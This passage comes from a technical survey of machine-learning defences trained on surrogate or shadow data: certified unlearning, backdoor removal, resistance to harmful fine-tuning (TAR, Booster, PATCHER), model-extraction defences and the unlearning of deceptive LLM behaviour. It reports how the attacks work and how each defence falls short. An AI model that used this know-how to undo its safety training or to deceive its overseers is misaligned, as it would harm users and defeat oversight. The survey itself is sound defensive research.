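At a distance of 0.1 this is 0.0083 times the gradient norm, and at 0.4 it is 0.033 times, four times as much. The total noise grows by slightly less than a factor of four, because the Newton error stays the same. If $G$, $\gamma$ and the gradient norm are all 1, $\Delta$ is 0.0016 with the original data, 0.0099 with the closer surrogate and 0.035 with the more distant one. Even the closer surrogate therefore requires about six times as much noise as the original data.

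The result also depends heavily on $\alpha$. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the factor from 0.083 to about 2.5, and at 0.01 the denominator is zero, so there is no guarantee.

A smaller surrogate also appears to carry a penalty. With 5,000 records and a distance of zero, the bound still adds 0.043 times the gradient norm, about as much as a distance of 0.5 would add at equal sizes. This penalty may be avoidable, because the proof weights the surrogate's Hessian by $n_s$ while the published algorithm weights it by $n$. Repeating the proof with the algorithm's weighting removes the size term.

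### When the distance is only an estimate

An owner who no longer has the source data cannot measure the total variation (TV) distance between it and the surrogate. Basaran and colleagues therefore bound this distance from above using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. They estimate the divergence in two parts. To compare how the two datasets assign labels, they train a second classifier on the surrogate and compare its predictions with the original classifier's. To compare the inputs, they generate inputs that are typical under the original classifier and train a small network to score how these differ from the surrogate's.

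Using an estimate means giving up the certificate, because the proof requires noise that matches or exceeds the true distance. The estimates are also likely to be low, because the divergence between the inputs is in theory the highest value any scoring function can reach, and training finds only one function, which may fall short. The generated inputs may also resemble the training data poorly, since a model trained only to separate classes may hold little information about what that data looked like.

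In the experiments, the estimates were close on average but sometimes too low. For one synthetic dataset with a known distance, the correct $\Delta$ was 0.23, and the estimate was 0.21 ± 0.12. On photographs of dogs, the three estimates were 0.51, 0.41 and 0.31, against reference values of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.25. With the source data, $\Delta$ was only 0.02.

A cautious owner could skip the estimate and assume the maximum distance of 1. In the example above, that would require about 2.4 times as much noise as a distance of 0.4. If the model still worked well enough with that much noise, the guarantee would not depend on how good the surrogate was, although the other assumptions would still have to hold.

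The surrogates caused little loss of accuracy. Basaran and colleagues removed a tenth of the training data from linear classifiers for three image collections, using surrogates with a different mix of classes. Test accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the same method's accuracy with the source data. They also removed handwritten digits from a model trained on the standard MNIST collection, using digits from US postal mail as the surrogate. Accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 91.3% using the source data. The update also had the intended effect. On the dog photographs, accuracy on the removed pictures fell from 84.6% to 73.6%, close to the 75.6% of a retrained model.

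However, the experiments behind these figures set $\varepsilon$ to 5,000 and $\delta$ to 1. With $\delta$ at 1, the guarantee is true of any two models, since no probability exceeds 1. Privacy research more typically uses an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, which would require about 36,000 times as much noise. Basaran and colleagues also chose the loss constants by hand, with a minimum curvature of 1.01 and a maximum of 1, which is impossible. They acknowledge that the noise may not meet the theoretical requirements. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a surrogate can supply the Hessian, but they don't show whether the model would still be useful after adding enough noise to certify it.

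### Robustness without the original images

Using a surrogate is harder when the defender wants to protect a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. The standard defence, adversarial training, alters the training images in this way and teaches the model to classify them correctly. *DataFreeShield* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examines how to do this for a model whose training images are private.

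They first tried replacing the missing images with real ones from elsewhere. They took a classifier trained on one collection of medical images and adversarially trained it on another. The two collections had different classes, so they used the original model's outputs as labels. A few pairs of collections gave the model some robustness, but all did much worse than the original data. CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles also did badly in most cases.

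Lee and colleagues then generated images from the model itself. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the model confidently assigns the image to a chosen class, its internal activations match averages stored during the original training, and neighbouring pixels are reasonably similar. They weight these three goals randomly for each batch to make the images more varied. During adversarial training, they train the model to match its original outputs on these images rather than the chosen classes, which may be wrong. They change a model parameter only when most batches would move it in the same direction.

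The table compares the generated images with CIFAR-10 for one network. Accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Medical images | Under attack, CIFAR-10 surrogate | Under attack, generated images | Unaltered images, generated surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 0.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% |
| Blood cells | 0.0% | 19.3% | 59.9% |
| Pathology slides | 0.0% | 25.4% | 33.1% |
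| Organ scans | 36.5% | 42.6% | 83.4% |

The generated images were better in every case, but the model often became much less useful. A rival defence that does not change the classifier's weights was 92% accurate on unaltered blood-cell images and 91% on pathology slides, though it gave almost no protection against AutoAttack. A hospital would be unlikely to accept a fall to 60% or 33%. The method did better on ordinary photographs, where the largest network tested on CIFAR-10 was 86.7% accurate on unaltered pictures and 43.7% accurate under attack.

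Lee and colleagues point out that adversarial training needs larger and more varied datasets than ordinary training. Even with the original data, robustness learned on the training images often carries over poorly to new ones, and using a surrogate widens the gap. The labels may also have been a problem for the similar-domain data, because a blood-cell classifier's output on a tissue slide probably contains little information about the boundaries between types of blood cell.

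### Why some defences tolerate a poor surrogate

Some defences against backdoors need much less from their surrogate data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training, so that the model gives any picture containing a trigger, such as a small square, the label the attacker wants. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender who has obtained a backdoored model and does not want to change its weights.

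Their defence puts a trainable network in front of the model to redraw each picture, and shuffles the model's output labels. If the shuffle turns "truck" into "cat", the front network has to redraw cats as something the model classifies as a truck. Changing pictures this drastically tends to destroy the trigger. The training loss includes a term to keep the final labels correct, because nothing else in the method guarantees accuracy on clean pictures.

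Chen and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 91.2% and an attack success rate of 100%. After they trained the front network on CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy was 90.5% and attack success was 1.1%. With CINIC-10 as the surrogate, accuracy was 88.4% and attack success was 1.4%. However, this was a mild test, because it used a single type of attack and CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 also includes pictures from CIFAR-10, which they do not mention removing.

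*BDFirewall* (2025) reports a harder test of another backdoor defence, replacing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Across 11 attacks, accuracy fell by 5.3% on average and attack success rose by 1.1%. The rise was largest for attacks such as Blended, which faintly overlays a second image on the whole picture. To isolate these triggers, the defence has to recognise the ordinary content around them, which is harder if it learned from different pictures.

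Chen and colleagues attribute REFINE's tolerance to its labels, which come from the original model, so the surrogate needs no correct labels of its own. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also used the original model's outputs as labels and still got poor results from other medical images. The classes that CINIC-10 shares with CIFAR-10 must also have helped. The two defences have different goals as well. REFINE aims to break a trigger, a specific pattern that drastic redrawing can destroy whichever pictures the front network learned from. Lee and colleagues' defence aims for robustness to adversarial examples, which has to hold around every picture the model might see, although the defender can train for it only around the pictures available.

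How much the defence changes the model also matters. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven backdoor defences using clean pictures from the model's own training set, new pictures from the same source, brightened pictures, synthetic pictures and, for CIFAR-10, pictures from ImageNet. Methods that make limited changes to the model lost slightly less accuracy on unfamiliar data than methods that fine-tune it. REFINE leaves the weights unchanged. Certified unlearning changes them only a little, because the update is multiplied by $m/(n-m)$, about 0.01 in the example above, so an error in the surrogate's Hessian distorts only a small correction.

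### Lost usefulness and lost protection

The training objective from the first section uses surrogate data in the term for the protected task and shadow data in the simulated attack. Poor surrogate data should therefore mainly make the model less useful or force the defender to add more noise, while poor shadow data should mainly leave the model open to attack. The backdoor experiments fit this pattern. When Chen and colleagues gave REFINE only a fifth of its usual data, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 83.9%, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%.

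Lost usefulness is also easier to notice than lost protection, which may stay hidden until someone attacks. Honest users will complain when the task works less well, and a defender can measure the loss with a few hundred real examples.

The distinction between surrogate and shadow data disappears when the same data serve both purposes. In adversarial training, the defender simulates attacks by altering the surrogate images, so a poor surrogate is also poor shadow data. This is why three of the medical classifiers defended with CIFAR-10 ended up both inaccurate and unprotected. In certified unlearning, a distant surrogate reduces only the model's usefulness if the owner knows how distant it is. If the owner underestimates the distance, the noise will be too weak to hide traces of the removed records.

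Shadow data can also make the model less useful. If a developer's collection of dangerous biology questions includes ordinary textbook questions, a defence trained on it may suppress textbook biology.

A worse surrogate occasionally improves protection. Wei and colleagues found that pictures from the model's own training set preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place, for example when they used plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack. Unfamiliar pictures moved the weights further from their starting values and removed more of the backdoor, though not consistently.

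Attackers can also exploit gaps in the protected data. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants a language model to lose its knowledge of a subject that the provider would never agree to delete, so the attacker requests the deletion of other subjects whose internal representations overlap with the target's. In the worst case, a Llama model's score for correct answers about demographic groups fell from 0.85 to 0.28, although none of the requests named those groups.

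Across all settings, the targets' scores fell by 0.33 on average, while those of a control group of unrelated subjects fell by 0.08. Random requests of the same size lowered the targets' scores by 0.05. A provider that tested only the deleted subjects and a general sample would probably have missed the damage to the targets. The unlearning methods in these tests used no retain data, so it is unclear how much a broad retain set would have helped.

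The defence requires the provider to list the subjects it wants to protect. It checks each deletion request for overlap with the list, then retrains the model on any threatened subjects after the deletion. In one test on general facts, this raised the score for the targeted subjects from 0.50 to 0.80, close to the original 0.84. But the score for the subjects the provider was supposed to delete also rose, from 0.38 to 0.59.

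## Training against simulated fine-tuning of released weights

A publisher of open weights cannot take the model back after release, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, so it has to build in any protection beforehand. It can filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

A publisher that already has a trained language model can instead train it further to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks. The shadow data usually consists of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The methods differ mainly in how long the simulated attack runs and how they score the result.

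### Task blocking

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) calls its version of this idea "task blocking". The defender needs one dataset for a desired task and another for a harmful task. This assumes that the defender already knows which use is harmful and has data resembling it.

In their experiment, both datasets came from one collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to recognise a person's profession, and the harmful task was to recognise their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to recognise gender from ten examples. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tuned the model on the harmful task for 16 steps. The defender then changed the starting weights to raise the attacker's loss while keeping the model good at recognising professions.

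The test attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps, but did hardly better than if it had started from random weights. Training the model only to hide gender, without the simulated fine-tuning, did not hinder the test attacker at all. The model was very small, though, and the test attacker's biographies came from the same collection as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues left testing the block against related datasets to future work.

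### TAR

TAR applies the same idea to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One version removes knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and another keeps the model refusing harmful requests. To remove knowledge about biological weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues used two sets of biology text as shadow data. Their task data were general text and ordinary conversations.

They first scrambled the model's internal representations of the biology text. This alone lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 70.5% to 27.3%, where guessing gives 25%. But fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average, so they trained the model against simulated attacks.

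In the inner attack, a copy of the model trains for 64 steps. Some simulated attackers use only biology text, while others start with harmless data and switch to biology partway through. At several points, TAR measures how evenly the copy spreads probability across possible next words, using biology text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. Tamirisa and colleagues set aside 20% of the shadow data for this scoring because earlier research had found that this kind of training works less well without separate scoring data.

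The outer update changes the original weights to make the attacked copy's predictions more evenly spread. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

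The outer update also includes a retain loss, which preserves the model's other abilities:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is text from the task data, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, and $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's internal activations. The second term penalises the model for representing ordinary text differently from how it did at the start of this training, when its weights were $\theta_0$.

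Across 26 attacks, most of which varied the learning rate, optimiser or other settings, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology averaged 35.2%. Two attacks used biology text that TAR had not trained on, and Tamirisa and colleagues report that the defence also worked against new data. But the model's accuracy on other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The refusal version did much worse. Its shadow data came from a set of conversations published by Anthropic, and the test attackers used Toxic-DPO, a set of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any fine-tuning attack, TAR's model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary one (31.4% success compared with 14.7%).

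The choice of simulated attackers made a large difference. Attackers who trained on harmful and harmless data one after the other raised accuracy to 58.7% against an early version of the biology defence. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the defence's training, accuracy after the 500-step test attacks fell to 29.7%. A publisher can therefore patch a weakness, but only if it finds it before release.

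Outside testing also led them to find two errors in their data handling. Their collection of ordinary conversations contained a lot of hazardous biology, so the retain loss had been preserving some of the knowledge they wanted to remove. A software fault also gave the test attackers data in orders already used to train the defence. After they fixed both problems, TAR still resisted attacks for 500 steps, but its resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the data order.

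### Booster

*Booster* (2024) simulates only one step of harmful fine-tuning. Huang, Hu and colleagues designed the method for companies that fine-tune models for customers, but a publisher of weights could use it too. It needs two sets of harmful requests, one paired with refusals and the other with harmful answers. They took 5,000 examples for each set from data based on BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for safety.

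Write $f(\theta)$ for the loss on the refusals and $h(\theta)$ for the loss on the harmful answers. Booster minimises

$$f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The bracketed term is how much one harmful step of size $\rho$ would lower the loss on harmful answers. Making it small means an attacker's early steps achieve little. Each update requires three gradients: one for the refusals, one for the harmful answers at the current weights, and one for the harmful answers after the simulated step.

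In the main test, 100 of the customer's 1,000 examples were harmful. After fine-tuning, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 33.7% of test requests, compared with 8.3% for Booster. When a fifth of the customer's data was harmful, the figures rose to 61.7% and 25.5%. The effect of this proportion matters because the defender cannot know it in advance. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which presents a later defence of the same type, makes the same assumption.

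Booster needs little shadow data. The share of harmful answers was 54.0% with 20 harmful examples, 5.1% with 50, and 4.0% with 5,000. However, the test attacker's harmful examples, though new, came from the same distribution as the defender's, so 50 examples may be enough to represent BeaverTails but not every attacker's data.

Huang and colleagues also limited their attacks to fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The more recent *Antibody* (2026) does the same. Someone who has downloaded a model can train all of its weights instead.

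### How PATCHER works

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) presents PATCHER, a defence against attackers who train all the weights. PATCHER simulates longer attacks than TAR or Booster and saves time by using each simulated attack for many updates.

The defender starts a round with weights $\theta$. It fine-tunes a copy on the shadow data for 300 steps, which gives the attacked weights $\theta_{\text{att}}$, and records the displacement

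$$\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta.$$

This is simply a list of how far the attack moved each weight. The defender then returns to the original weights and trains them for 1,000 steps on $D_{\text{safe}}$, a set of harmful requests with safe answers, to minimise

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L(\theta+\delta;\,D_{\text{safe}}) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta;\,D_{\text{safe}}).$$

The first term trains the model to answer safely with the displacement added to its weights, and the second trains it to answer safely without the displacement. $\delta$ stays fixed while $\theta$ changes over these 1,000 steps. The defender then runs a new attack from the new weights and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in all.

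TAR also treats an attack as a fixed displacement, but uses it for only one update. PATCHER uses each displacement for 1,000 updates, so its 15,000 updates require only 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for each update would require 4.5 million.

Both the attack and the defence use a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and process four examples per step. The developers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A higher value makes the model more resistant, but at 1 the model may give incoherent answers even before an attack.

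Unlike TAR, which has a retain loss, PATCHER has no separate loss term for ordinary abilities. This does not seem to have made its model less useful than one given standard safety training. When the developers fine-tuned both models on a mixture of harmful examples and general instructions, PATCHER's model scored 41.9% on the general exam MMLU and the other scored 35.7%.

### The effect of attack length in theory

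The developers justify the longer simulated attacks with a proposition about gradients. To improve the released weights, the defender would ideally use the gradient $g$, which describes how the loss on safe answers after the real attack depends on the weights before it. PATCHER instead uses $\hat g$, the gradient of that loss at the end of the simulated attack. If the simulated attack takes $T_{\text{sim}}$ steps and the real one takes $T_{\text{real}}$ steps, which must be at least as many, then for a small learning rate $\eta$

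$$\frac{\lVert \hat g - g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert} \;\le\; \eta\,\big(M_{\text{harm}}\,T_{\text{real}} + M_{\text{safe}}\,G\,(T_{\text{real}}-T_{\text{sim}})\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

$M_{\text{harm}}$ and $M_{\text{safe}}$ are the maximum curvatures of the losses on harmful and safe answers. $G$ is an upper bound on the ratio of the gradient's size on harmful answers to its size on safe ones during the steps that the simulation misses.

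The first term arises because changing the starting weights also changes the path of the attack, an effect that $\hat g$ leaves out. It remains even if the simulated and real attacks have the same length. The second term arises because the simulated attack stops early, and it shrinks as $T_{\text{sim}}$ approaches $T_{\text{real}}$.

Suppose the learning rate is $10^{-5}$, the real attack takes 2,000 steps, both curvatures are 10 and $G$ is 1. Without the $O(\eta^2)$ term, the bound on the error is 0.395 for a simulated attack of 50 steps, 0.37 for 300 steps and 0.2 for 2,000 steps. An error below 1 guarantees that a small enough step in PATCHER's direction lowers the loss after the real attack. With curvatures of 100, the bound would be 2 even for attacks of equal length, which is too large to give this guarantee.

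In the experiments, protection improved quickly as the developers lengthened the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300. They see this as close to what the proposition predicts. The proposition does predict an improvement, but against a 2,000-step attack the longer simulation closes only 250 steps of a 1,950-step gap, so it lowers the main part of the bound by at most 13%. Most of the improvement must have another explanation, perhaps that 50 steps are too few to move the weights in the directions a real attack would take.

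The proposition also assumes that the simulated and real attackers use identical data, the same learning rate and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW. The bound has no term for differences between the simulated and real attackers' data, so it can't predict how well PATCHER will work against an attacker who uses different data.

### Attackers with other data

The developers tested this mainly on a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The shadow data were harmful answers from BeaverTails. The test attacker fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school maths problems. The harmful examples came from a different part of BeaverTails, from PKU-SafeRLHF (a later collection by some of the same researchers) or from Toxic-DPO.

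They then gave the model harmful requests from three benchmarks and had another language model, Qwen3-Max, score its answers from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5. The table compares ordinary safety training with PATCHER. The results are averages over five runs, with the difference in percentage points in brackets.

| Attacker's harmful data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
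|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% → 18.2% (37.8) | 38.8% → 18.1% (20.7) | 58.6% → 26.5% (32.1) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% → 37.1% (33.3) | 29.8% → 18.8% (11.0) | 66.6% → 47.8% (18.8) |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% → 71.4% (4.7) | 25.2% → 15.7% (9.5) | 71.1% → 57.3% (13.8) |

On AdvBench, PATCHER's benefit falls from 37.8 percentage points to 33.3 and then to 4.7. The runs vary enough that the first drop and the remaining 4.7 points could both be chance, but the second drop is far too large to be. On the other two benchmarks, the benefit already falls clearly with PKU-SafeRLHF.

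PATCHER may do worse against Toxic-DPO because that dataset resembles the shadow data less. But Toxic-DPO may also be a stronger attack, and a strong enough attack will defeat a defence whatever data the defender used. Against ordinary safety training, Toxic-DPO succeeded on 76.1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 56.0% for the BeaverTails attack.

The BeaverTails benchmark gives some evidence against this. Toxic-DPO was the weakest of the three attacks there, yet PATCHER's benefit fell from 20.7 points to 9.5. But a weaker attack leaves less harm to prevent. PATCHER prevented 53% of the attack's successes with BeaverTails data, 37% with PKU-SafeRLHF and 38% with Toxic-DPO. By this measure, protection falls when the attacker uses another collection, but it falls about as much with PKU-SafeRLHF as with Toxic-DPO.

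A test that changed only the harmless part of the attacker's data provides better evidence. The developers kept the harmful examples from BeaverTails but replaced the maths problems with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. The attack's average success across the three benchmarks fell slightly against ordinary safety training, from 51.1% to 48.8%, but doubled against PATCHER, from 20.9% to 42.8%. A stronger attack cannot explain the rise against PATCHER, because the new mixture was not stronger against the ordinary model.

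The developers suggest that general instructions resemble harmful requests more than maths problems do, and so interfere more with what PATCHER has taught the model. The simulated attacker trained on harmful examples alone, so neither mixture matched its data exactly. The developers did not report how much the results varied between runs in this test, but the difference is large. A publisher that tests its defence should therefore vary the harmless part of the attacker's data too.

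To separate the effect of the harmful data from the attack's strength, the developers could reduce the number of Toxic-DPO examples until the attack succeeds against ordinary safety training as often as the BeaverTails attack does. If PATCHER still did worse against Toxic-DPO, the attack's strength would not be the reason. They could also use Toxic-DPO as the shadow data and see whether the defence then holds against it.

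Even these three collections are fairly similar, since all consist of harmful requests with compliant answers. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) describes a harder test, in which the defender trains with examples of toxic writing and the attacker uses harmful questions and answers.

### Doubts about the size of the benefit

The size of PATCHER's benefit depends heavily on which model scores the answers. The developers repeated the scoring for the BeaverTails attack with four other judge models. With these judges, the success rate on AdvBench was 19.5% to 31.1% for ordinary safety training and 14.0% to 21.9% for PATCHER, a benefit of 5.5 to 9.2 points, compared with 37.8 points with the original judge.

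All four judges still ranked PATCHER first among the defences they compared. But a stricter judge should lower both models' success rates, whereas these judges substantially lowered only the ordinary model's. Two of them gave PATCHER a higher rate than Qwen3-Max had given it. The developers do not explain this.

A student also labelled 200 AdvBench answers by hand. The student labelled 51 as harmful and Qwen3-Max labelled 54, with 42 in common. This suggests that Qwen3-Max's overall rate is about right, though its errors could still favour one defence over another. The other judges scored only the BeaverTails attack, so it is unclear whether their scores would show the same large drop with Toxic-DPO.

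The comparison with TAR is not very informative either. After the BeaverTails attack, TAR's attack success rate on AdvBench was 91.2%, worse than that of ordinary safety training. But PATCHER's developers gave TAR's simulated attacks a weight of 4.0, which Tamirisa and colleagues used for biology, rather than the 0.1 they used for refusal. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PATCHER's developers instead used TAR's official model weights, and the attack success rate was 80.8% for TAR, 90.7% for ordinary safety training and 56.4% for PATCHER.

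Their test of Booster was fairer because they tried a range of settings for it. Its success rate was 57.4%, about the same as that of ordinary safety training. This supports their view that simulating one step does not prepare a model for an attacker who trains all the weights.

### When longer simulated attacks stop helping

Lengthening PATCHER's simulated attack beyond 300 steps brought smaller and smaller improvements. The paper suggests that this is because the simulated and real attackers have different data. Both attacks probably move the weights in similar directions at first, but they diverge as each continues to train on its own data, and the defender may be training against weights that the real attack never reaches.

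There are at least two other plausible explanations for why the improvements slow down. One is that the simulated attack is already about as strong as the real one. The simulated attacker trains only on harmful examples, while 80% of the test attacker's data are maths. In 2,000 steps of four examples each, the test attacker processes about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats. The simulated attacker processes the same number in 400 steps.

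The other possibility is that longer attacks make the displacement outdated sooner. A second proposition in the paper bounds the error from reusing a displacement, and part of that bound grows with the product of the attack's length and the number of updates that reuse the displacement. If the defender doubles the attack's length but still reuses the displacement for 1,000 updates, this part of the bound doubles. Giving both attackers the same data would test the developers' explanation, because if longer simulated attacks still stopped helping, different data could not be the reason.

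### Changes to the attacker's procedure

PATCHER also becomes weaker when the attacker trains differently. Raising the test attacker's learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ increased the attack's average success rate against PATCHER to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% against ordinary safety training. When the attacker first used DPO to train the model to prefer harmful answers over its own refusals, the average success rate was 44.6% against PATCHER and 46.8% against ordinary safety training. In that test, PATCHER did worse than ordinary safety training on the BeaverTails benchmark.

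*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a defence that trains reasoning models to stop deceiving people. The defence held against an attacker with ten examples, even at twice the simulated learning rate. At three times the rate, the share of test answers flagged as deceptive rose from 3.3% to 72.9% for one model and from 7.8% to 49.5% for another.

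Training against two learning rates instead of one reduced these figures to 37.7% and 32.0%. However, the models also became worse at keeping secrets when secrecy was justified. In ten such cases, the first model kept four secrets and the second kept one, whereas the original models had kept nine and ten. These results fit *TamperBench*'s finding that current defences of this type largely fail when testers try many attack settings.

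### Computing costs

PATCHER's developers measured the time and graphics-processor memory that each method needed in their experiments.

| Method | Simulated attack | Hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | None | 1.00 | 35 |
| Booster | 1 step for every update | 3.32 | 54 |
| TAR | 64 steps for every update | 2.50 | 71 |
| PATCHER | 300 steps for every 1,000 updates | 2.25 | 44 |
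| PATCHER, parallel version | 500 steps, alongside the updates | 1.55 | 91 |

In the parallel version, one set of processors runs the attacks while another uses slightly out-of-date displacements to train the defence. This version gave similar protection on AdvBench in less time, but needed about twice the memory in total.

TAR's time is low partly because the developers ran it for only 250 updates, while Booster and PATCHER each had 15,000. Tamirisa and colleagues used 750 updates, or 48,000 attack steps, for the biology defence and trained on eight processors with 80 GB of memory each. These runs take little compute compared with training a large language model from scratch, but a publisher would have to repeat the training for every change in settings it wanted to try.

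A publisher could also use more compute for PATCHER than its developers did in their main experiments. When they used each displacement for 200 updates instead of 1,000, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 18.2% to 8.8%. If the total number of updates stayed the same, this would take 22,500 attack steps instead of 4,500. But the attacker in this test used BeaverTails, and running more simulated attacks on the same shadow data may do little against someone with different data.

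## Training against simulated copying through queries

Even if a company keeps a model's weights private, someone can copy the model by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training their own model on the pairs. Researchers usually call this model extraction when the target is a classifier and distillation when it is a language model. In distillation, the copied model is called the teacher and the copy is called the student. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent queries through third-party services to avoid detection.

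A company that sells access to a model controls the answers it returns but doesn't see what customers do with them. To simulate a copier, the company has to guess which queries the copier will send, what model the copier will train and what task the copy is for.

### Wrong answers for unusual queries

One early defence avoided most of this guessing by assuming that a copier's queries look different from a customer's. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) found that a CIFAR-10 classifier usually gave one class a high probability when it received ordinary test images, but was much less confident about the queries from two known attacks, one of which sent pictures from CIFAR-100.

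Adaptive Misinformation uses this difference to decide which queries to answer truthfully. Alongside the real model $f$, the defender trains a second model $\hat f$ to give wrong answers. If $y_{\max}$ is the highest probability that the real model gives any class, the service returns

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{1000\,(y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

The factor of 1,000 makes $\alpha$ change sharply around the threshold $\tau$. When $y_{\max}$ is 0.01 above $\tau$, $\alpha$ is about 0.00005 and the customer gets the true answer, but when it is 0.01 below, the customer gets the false one.

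The defender trains the real model to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees the shadow data, which are a set of unusual pictures. For a model that recognises 17 kinds of flower, Kariyappa and Qureshi used photographs of indoor scenes as shadow data, and their test copier sent 50,000 pictures from ImageNet. The copy was only 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that reduced the real model's accuracy by the same amount. That reduction was considerable, from 98.2% to about 91%. Shadow data for this defence apparently don't have to resemble the copier's pictures closely, as long as both differ from flowers.

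The assumption about unusual queries has since become weaker. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, point out that developers now train large models on varied public data, and that copiers can collect similar data themselves. For a general-purpose language model, it is hard to define an unusual query, because a copier's maths problem looks just like a pupil's homework.

Better-chosen queries also weaken Adaptive Misinformation on image classifiers. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) tested the defence on a model that recognises 200 bird species, with the defence set to lower the model's accuracy by one percentage point. When the copier sent general photographs, the defence raised the copy's error rate from 41.3% to 64.7%. When the copier sent ImageNet pictures from classes that overlap with the bird species, the error rate rose only from 40.3% to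 53.8%.

### A decoy built for known queries

BODAME, the decoy model that Mori and colleagues proposed in 2021, also works best when copiers and customers send different inputs. Mori and colleagues prove this for two extreme cases. In the first, the copier's queries cover the same inputs as the customers', and the copier's model can represent any function the decoy can. The copy can match the decoy on every input customers send. The decoy must stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true model on those inputs, so the copy does too, and the defence fails.

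In the second case, the inputs are single numbers, and the copier sends numbers from a different range than customers do. The copy's error has no upper limit, because the defender can return arbitrarily wrong answers in the copier's range without affecting any customer.

Most practical cases lie in between. Mori and colleagues tested one such case with a model that predicts the quality of white wines from 11 measurements. They shifted the copier's data by adding random noise to each measurement, and the larger the shift, the better the defence worked. A simpler defence, rounding the predictions to whole numbers, barely helped.

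Mori and colleagues built the decoy for 300 known queries, then kept it fixed and trained new copies on 300 fresh queries, repeating this 50 times. The new copies had almost the same error as the original copy, so the decoy's effect was not limited to the queries it was built for. The decoy reduced the owner's accuracy, raising mean squared error from 1.377 to 1.477.

This is a mild test of transfer, because the fresh queries were the copier's existing data with new noise from the same distribution, and the defender still knew what type of model the copier would train and with what settings. In a second test, on handwritten digits, a decoy protected a model for 0, 1 and 2 from a copier who sent pictures of 7, 8 and 9. The decoy lowered the copy's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted when the copier sent 768 new queries. But a copier who wants a model for 0, 1 and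 2 would presumably send pictures of those digits if it had any.

### Steering the copier's training

Gradient redirection, which Mazeika and colleagues proposed in 2022, slightly alters the probabilities in every answer so that training on them moves a copy's weights in a direction the defender has chosen. It alters answers for customers and copiers alike, so it doesn't depend on copiers sending unusual queries.

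Suppose the model gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck, and the defender allows a total change of 0.2. The defender calculates how far extra probability on each class would push the copy's weights in the chosen direction. If truck is best and dog is worst, the defender moves 0.1 from dog to truck and returns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues prove that moving probability from the worst classes to the best one is always the optimal change within the limit.

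They push every weight in the same direction on every query. This worked better than pushing each update away from its own correct direction, where the pushes from different queries can cancel out.

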